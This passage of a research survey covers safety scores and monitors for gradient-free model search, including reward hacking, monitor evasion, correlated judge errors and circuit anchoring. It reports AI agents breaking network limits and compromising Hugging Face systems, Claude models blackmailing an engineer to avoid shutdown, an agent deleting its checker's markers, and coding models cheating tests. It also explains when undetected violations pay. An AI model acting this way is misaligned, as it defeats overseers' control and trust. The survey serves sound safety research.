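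Vesper's runs were too few to show whether this happened, and no published experiment seems to have tracked a detector's miss rate over many generations of selection. A team could measure the miss rate by having people read a random sample of unflagged candidates at several points in the search, including some top scorers. It could also keep a second detector, built differently, that never influences which candidates survive. If the second detector starts flagging many candidates that the first one passes, the search has probably begun to select for hacks that the first one misses.

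## Designing a safety score that will be selected on

A team that wants a gradient-free search to produce a safe model has to decide whether to use the safety score to select models. If it does, the search will select for the score's mistakes as well as for safety. Leaving the score out of selection keeps it informative, but the model may become less safe while the search improves something else.

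### Leaving safety out of the search

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, measured how far safety can decline when the training score ignores it. They took three small language models that already refused nearly all harmful requests, and improved their reasoning with two self-training methods, in which a model practises on problems it generates itself. They then tested the models on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. Under both methods, refusals fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% within 500 training steps, with most of the loss in the first 200. These are the results for one of the methods, EVOL-RL:

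| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4 billion weights | 99.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemma, 2 billion weights | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 96.2% | 72.1% |

Both methods use gradients, so these figures don't give a rate for gradient-free search. There are reasons to expect some decline there too, because a merge coefficient scales everything a source model learned, and an evolution strategy lets weights that don't affect the score drift. But nobody seems to have tracked refusals through a gradient-free search that scored only capability.

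When Liu, Fu and Ho added a second neural network that penalized unsafe answers, refusals fell less, but reasoning also improved less. Including safety doesn't always limit other improvements that much. For example, the merging methods that Hammoud and colleagues tuned on safety data did well on both safety and expertise.

A team can estimate the risk for its own search by testing random candidates before any selection. If capability and safety are unrelated in this sample, selecting for capability should do little harm, and the team can save the safety test for later. If their correlation is −0.5 and both scores follow bell curves, the most capable of 1,000 candidates will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations less safe than a typical one. This estimate is only a rough guide, because a long search may reach models unlike any in the random sample.

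### Trying the score on models that do nothing

Before using a safety score in a search, it's worth checking how it rates candidates whose safety is obvious. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026) examines a public leaderboard for robot-control models whose scoring code had a defect that penalized models for succeeding at their tasks. Anyone who used the leaderboard to pick the safest model would have tended to pick a less capable one.

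The leaderboard's revised scoring code has the opposite problem. It penalizes some events at the end of failed attempts and adds a contact penalty at every step, so failing still raises the measured risk. In one comparison of two robot models, 19.3% of the safety gap came from falls recorded at the last step of failed attempts. A search that used this score would select partly for competence, but the result would be reported as safety.

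*Rewarding Success as Risk* recommends running a "null policy", a controller that does nothing, after every change to the scoring code. It also recommends reporting safety costs separately for successes and failures, and keeping logs detailed enough that a corrected evaluator can rescore old attempts without repeating them. For a language model, the equivalent null policies would be one that refuses everything, one that returns an empty answer and one that repeats a word until the time limit. If any of them gets a high safety score, a search may well find a real model that behaves the same way.

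### Sums, thresholds and final checks

A team can add the safety score to the other scores, require every candidate to reach a minimum, or keep the score for one check at the end. The choice affects which candidate wins. Here are three invented merges:

| Merge | Mathematics accuracy | Refusal rate | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 98% | 79.0% |
| B | 70% | 93% | 81.5% |
| C | 64% | 96% | 80.0% |

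The average favours B, because ten points on mathematics outweigh five points on refusals. Any weighted sum fixes how much of a gain on one score offsets a loss on another, as in the medical merges of Zhao and colleagues. Requiring a refusal rate of at least 95% rules out B and selects C. If the search uses only the mathematics score and the team checks refusals at the end, the search selects B, B fails the check, and the team has no model to release.

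A threshold prevents the search from trading safety for capability, but only as far as the measurement is accurate. For example, a team might have 1,000 candidates, of which 900 truly refuse 93% of harmful requests and 100 refuse 97%, with the less safe ones all better at mathematics. If the team tests each candidate on its own random sample of 200 requests and requires a 95% refusal rate, each of the 900 has about a 17% chance of passing by luck. About 150 of them will pass, and the team will select the one that is best at mathematics. With 2,000 requests per candidate, fewer than one of the 900 would pass on average. Candidates near a threshold therefore need the longest test, and the search will keep producing them if safer models tend to be less capable.

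Thresholds also give a search no direction when every candidate fails. One remedy is to rank all passing candidates above all failing ones, then order the passing ones by capability and the failing ones by safety. The search first improves safety until candidates pass, then improves capability without falling back below the threshold.

A final check gives an uninflated result if the team runs it only once, on a single chosen model, with fresh requests and a judge not used in the search. It can't steer the search, so it works best alongside a threshold or a sum.

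### Penalties that are too small

A score that subtracts a penalty for detected violations is a weighted sum, and some violations may go undetected. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Optimization can favour breaking the rule whenever that yields more reward on average, after penalties, than obeying it.

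In the simplest case, a violation adds $g$ to the score, the monitor catches it with probability $p$, and the penalty is $c$. Violating pays when

$$g > pc.$$

If a violation adds ten points to the score and the monitor catches one in five, the penalty has to exceed 50 points for violations to lower the average score. If further training makes violations harder to spot, so that the monitor catches only one in 20, the penalty has to exceed 200 points. This is why Baum argues that more training can make an agent less safe even though the rules and the penalty stay the same. The calculation also applies to a search over weights, because selection acts on a candidate's average score.

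In *hacktrace* (2026), a study of language models that write code, small penalties failed because cheating remained the best option on problems where no honest solution passed the visible tests. The penalties came from two detectors, one trained on the model's behaviour and one on its own reports. At low penalty strength, an answer that cheated to pass the visible tests still earned 0.56 or 0.66, depending on the detector, while an answer that failed them earned about −0.08.

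With a much larger penalty, cheating fell to 0.3% of answers with the behaviour detector and 1.2% with the self-report detector. The self-report detector also often flagged honest answers, which lowered their reward by about two units. The two detectors still led to similar rates of honest success, so the false alarms did no clear harm in those runs. In a search that keeps only the top few candidates, a false alarm that lowers the score by that much could eliminate a good one.

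Some developers use a hard gate instead. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of a coding model ran each submission in a separate environment and had a language-model judge inspect those that passed the tests. Any submission that the judge classified as a successful hack got zero reward. If an honest failure also gets zero, a detected hack scores no worse than a failure, so an agent that can't solve a problem loses nothing by trying a hack that the judge might miss.

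*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tests the difference between correcting a false reward and also adding a penalty, using GRPO, the gradient-based method described earlier. In each training step, a stronger checker audited eight groups of answers. Late in training, 46% of answers were still hacks when the audit only replaced the false reward with the correct one, compared with 0.04% when it also imposed a penalty. Even with full auditing, correcting the reward without a penalty left hacking rates of 21%, 1% and 8% in three runs.

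A larger penalty did not always work better. In another setting, a larger penalty held hacking to about 2% early on, but the rate rose to 10% within about 20 steps and to 45% after the researchers restarted the optimizer. All of these experiments used gradient-based training, and a gradient-free search with the same penalties might behave differently.

Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, consider agents that can work to lower $p$, a possibility the simple formula leaves out. They conclude that rare audits with large penalties can deter every type of agent if evidence of misconduct survives attempts to hide it and the agent can't learn in advance what will be audited. If the agent can erase the evidence, the designer has to make concealment harder or reduce the gain from violating, for instance by giving credit for stopping. With stronger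 auditing, the violations that still occur are also better hidden.

Their main example comes from July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke out of their network restrictions and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. The agents were supposed to exploit particular weaknesses and submit secret strings as proof. Many already had the strings by unauthorized means, but they kept attacking because the benchmark's published description led them to expect a check on how they got the strings. They looked for ways to defeat that check, but OpenAI's scoring code did not perform it.

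### Panels of judges

Using several judges should raise the chance of catching a violation. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) derives an upper bound of $(1-s)^K$ on the long-run rate of gaming, assuming that $K$ independent checks each catch a false claim with probability $s$ and that a caught claim earns no reward. With three checks that each catch 80% of false claims, the bound is 0.8%.

This argument depends mostly on the assumption that the checks' errors are independent. If all the checks miss the same kind of false claim, and one false claim in ten is of that kind, adding more checks of the same sort will never bring the share of false claims that go undetected below 10%. A search makes this worse because it tends to concentrate on whatever passes the checks.

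Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what correlated errors do to a panel that averages its scores. They treat each judge's score as the true quality plus an error, and split the errors into a part that all judges share, called common-mode error, and a part particular to each judge. Averaging shrinks the second part and leaves the first untouched. If every judge's error has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$, a panel of $J$ judges is worth

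$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With five judges and a correlation of 0.5, that is 5/3, or about 1.7. However many judges the team adds, the panel can never be worth more than $1/\rho$, which here is two.

To link this to search, Afrin and Shihab bound how much the winner's panel score overstates its quality on average. For $K$ candidates whose errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, and leaving aside any constant bias, the overstatement is at most

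$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log K}{J_{\text{eff}}}}.$$

The table applies this to 1,000 candidates.

| Panel | Worth in independent judges | Bound, in standard deviations of one judge's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 judge | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| 5 judges, correlation 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| 5 judges, correlation 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 20 judges, correlation 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
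| 5 judges, no correlation | 5.0 | 1.7 |

Going from five judges to an unlimited number lowers the bound only from 2.9 to 2.6. Replacing the five with judges whose errors are unrelated would lower it to 1.7. Money for more judging is therefore better spent on different kinds of judge, such as a program that runs code or a human specialist, than on more language models with similar training.

In one of Afrin and Shihab's experiments, four neural-network judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. In another, panels of up to five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The five-judge panel picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, and its scores were less inflated. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average at picking correct answers. The panel that used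 the plain average chose a correct answer on 10% of the problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the candidates. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of items, so judges might find it easier to choose among a stronger model's answers.

The bound covers adaptive search only if the judges' errors still satisfy its assumptions when the search uses earlier scores to choose new candidates. An evolutionary search is likely to break this condition. If a merge is selected because the judges overrate its confident tone, its offspring will inherit the tone, and the judges' errors on the next generation will no longer average zero.

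### Why agreement isn't enough

Afrin and Shihab prove that an error shared by all the judges can't be detected from their scores alone, so agreement among judges isn't enough reason to trust a candidate. Suppose five judges each give a merged model a safety score of 9 out of 10. The model may deserve a 9, or it may deserve a 5 and every judge has added four points because its answers open with a polite warning. The scores are the same in both cases, so no statistic calculated from them can distinguish the two.

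Disagreement between judges measures only the errors that averaging their scores already reduces. Penalising candidates when judges disagree could even favour a model whose exploit fools every judge over a good model they disagree about.

To detect an error the judges share, the team needs an anchor, a measure of quality from outside the panel, such as an exact check of the answer or a careful human review. Anchors can have errors too. If the team subtracts one reviewer's rating from all five judges' scores, any mistake by the reviewer appears in all five differences and looks like a mistake the judges share. The team can avoid this by using two anchors with unrelated errors. It calculates how far each judge's scores differ from each anchor, then measures how the two sets of differences vary together. The anchors' errors cancel on average, leaving the judges' errors.

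This works in simulation, but suitable anchors are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two neural-network judges from different families and found a correlation of 0.42 between the judges' rankings of mathematics answers. On open-ended prompts, the correlation was −0.21, so each judge tended to prefer the answers that the other ranked lower. Most safety questions are open-ended. The method also needs a lot of data. With 80 pairs of answers, the guarantee that Afrin and Shihab derived from two anchors was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs.

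### Whole populations under safety tests

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates many generations of models in which safety tests determine which models leave descendants. Each model is a set of "beliefs", and each belief has an alignment signal, which measures how good it looks on the test, and a true value, which measures how much good it does. A deceptive belief looks good on the test but does harm.

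The test consists of questions that each activate some of a model's beliefs. The model's fitness is the average alignment signal of the activated beliefs, and fitter models are more likely to reproduce. True value has no effect on reproduction except through its correlation with the signal. Before selection, if the two numbers follow a joint bell curve centred on zero with correlation $\rho$, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

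$$\frac14 - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi},$$

which is 25% with no correlation, about 17% at 0.5 and about 10% at 0.8.

In the simplest runs, where offspring were exact copies of their parents, selection with a worthless test ($\rho = 0$) raised the deceptive share to about 35% on average. With a perfect test ($\rho = 1$), there were no deceptive beliefs. Final fitness stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43 across this range, so somebody watching only the test scores couldn't have told the perfect test from the worthless one.

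Letting offspring mutate, by randomly swapping one belief for another, made selection much more effective at raising the score. Under strong selection, final fitness rose from 0.70 without mutation to 0.96 with it. True value did not improve, and in the runs with mutation it was slightly lower under strong selection than under weak.

Eicher then compared ways of improving the test with leaving it fixed. Adaptive tests, which targeted deceptive beliefs that had become common, did not raise fitness significantly and lowered true value by 0.060. An evaluator that gradually got better at telling real value from apparent value cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points and seemed to raise true value, though not quite significantly. This evaluator also lowered fitness by 0.101. Combining the two with mutation raised true value by 0.122 and cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points.

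Eicher concludes that this combination was the only scenario to improve all three measures. The reported statistics support an improvement in two of them, but the change in fitness, −0.006, is indistinguishable from zero. Keeping fitness steady may still be a good outcome, since the evaluator was getting stricter.

The simulation does not show that the same combination would work on real models. Eicher didn't test the ingredients in pairs, so the improvement might have come mostly from the better evaluator and mutation. The evaluator also improved by assumption, because the program directly raised the correlation between signal and value, and raising it is the hard part in practice. Targeting deceptive beliefs with an adaptive test requires knowing which beliefs are deceptive. The simpler results are more transferable: test scores stayed flat while true value varied widely, and stronger selection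 on an unimproved test did not produce better models.

### Filtering on a detector or training on it

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, MacDermott (2025) argues that whether a misalignment detector stays reliable depends heavily on how developers use it, though many researchers worry that any use during development will spoil it. Training on the detector pushes a model toward whatever satisfies it, which may be concealment. Developers who filter instead produce models without reference to the detector, then discard those it flags.

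Suppose 20% of a company's training runs produce a misaligned model, and its detector flags 80% of misaligned models and 5% of good ones. The company repeats training until a model passes. Of all runs, 4% produce a misaligned model that passes and 76% produce a good model that passes, so the model it keeps has a 5% chance of being misaligned. This chance doesn't depend on how many models the company rejects first, because each run is an independent draw from the same process. If the company instead trained on the detector and every model learned to pass, passing would provide no evidence that a model is good, and the chance of misalignment could remain at 20%.

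The counting argument behind the Ladder also supports MacDermott in a case where the attempts aren't really draws from one process, because a team may change its training after each failure. If the team sees only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass, every earlier attempt must have failed, so the team could have written down its whole sequence of attempts in advance. 100 attempts can therefore overfit the detector's random errors no more than 100 fixed candidates could. This no longer holds if the team revises the training using the detector's reasons or how close each model came to passing.

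Filtering gives little protection if most models are misaligned to begin with. If 90% of training runs produced misaligned models, a model that passed the same detector would have a 65% chance of being misaligned. A filter also accepts any model above a threshold, whereas a search for the best detector score selects a model at the extreme of the scale, where a rare flaw in the detector matters most.

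Repeated filtering in an evolutionary search weakens the difference further, because candidates inherit traits from those that passed. In the company's example, 5% of the models that pass are misaligned. If these models share a trait that the detector misses, and that trait also raises their capability scores enough to give them 10% more offspring, they will make up nearly half the population after 30 generations. The detector would flag none of them. Ofria's digital organisms got past his test in the same way. Filtering once at the end of a search is therefore much safer than filtering in every generation, though it may leave the team with few candidates or none.

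A reply to MacDermott, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many measures related to alignment, so developers can't keep all of them out of training. It argues that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful held out, and that the held-out measures determine how well a team can measure alignment afterwards. For a search, this suggests using a judge that takes little compute in the fitness score and keeping the best judge for the final evaluation. This helps only if the two judges make different mistakes. A team could test this by selecting strongly on the first judge's score and measuring whether the second becomes worse at spotting the bad behaviour that remains.

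*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic that used a test of fictional dilemmas, in which older Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training directly on situations like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas brought misbehaviour on the test close to zero, although the training examples looked quite unlike the test.

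According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses to situations like the test reduced blackmail from 22% to 15%, and training on the same responses with ethical reasoning written out reduced it to 3%. Three million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that imitated the test. These results come from gradient training rather than selection among candidates, but a merge search scored only on the blackmail test could also improve its score without making the model safer in other situations. A second set of blackmail scenarios would not reveal this problem.

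### Hidden prompts

Keeping a test's prompts secret can prevent developers from training on them directly. MLCommons, an industry consortium, offers developers practice prompts for its AILuminate safety benchmark and uses a separate hidden set for official results. A developer can run a search on the practice prompts as often as it likes. If the resulting model refuses 99% of harmful requests in the practice set and 94% in the hidden one, the gap suggests that the search fitted the model to the practice set.

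A small gap is less informative if the same judge scores both sets, since any loophole in the judge applies to both. Secrecy also becomes less effective if developers can submit many versions and see exact scores, though a limit on submissions or a rule like the Ladder's would slow this.

### Anchoring the part of the model that refuses

Every design so far measures what a model writes. Liu, Fu and Ho instead tried to preserve safety by keeping part of the model's internal computation fixed. Their method, circuit anchoring, uses a transcoder. This is a separately trained network that describes a layer's activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

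The first step is to find the features that support refusal. For each harmful prompt, the program scores each feature by multiplying its activity by its estimated effect on the probability of refusing. Liu, Fu and Ho kept the features that scored highly in all three of their prompt collections, between 1.2% and 1.8% of the total. When they switched these features off in the Llama model, refusals of new harmful requests fell from 96.2% to 48.7%. Changing an equal number of random features had no consistent effect. The selected features are therefore important to refusal but don't fully account for it.

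In the second step, the model trains for capability as usual, with a penalty for changing the activity of the chosen features. The refusal rate stayed above 95% in all three models under both self-training methods, while reasoning improved about as much as without the penalty. The result also held for a Gemma model with nine billion weights and for runs of up to 5,000 steps.

There are two reasons for caution. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* gives the penalty strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, and the difference matters because refusals on the Llama model reached only about 90% at a strength of 0.5. Stronger penalties also made the models refuse more harmless requests. At the chosen setting, they refused fewer than 18% of these, which could still mean one in six.

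The published method uses gradients both to find the features and to apply the penalty. Only the first use seems unavoidable, and it happens once, before training. A gradient-free search could run each candidate on reference prompts, measure how far the chosen features have moved from their values in the original model, and reject any candidate that exceeds a limit. Nobody has published a test of this.

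The measurement could fail in a search over weights because the transcoder was trained to describe the original model and may describe a merged or randomly altered one badly. A candidate might also keep the measured features steady while its later layers stop using them to produce refusals. The search would then select for errors in the distance, as it would with any imperfect score.

The search also must not be able to change the reference measurements. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) survey agents that alter their own weights, memory, tools or structure. They warn that if a safety check is part of the system being revised, the optimizer can revise the check too. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114 did this by removing the markers its checker relied on. A search over weights can leave the transcoder and the judge untouched, which makes circuit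 anchoring easier to test there. A first experiment could run the same merge search twice, once with a limit on feature movement and once with a threshold on refusal rate, and compare the winners on image-based attacks that neither search had used.
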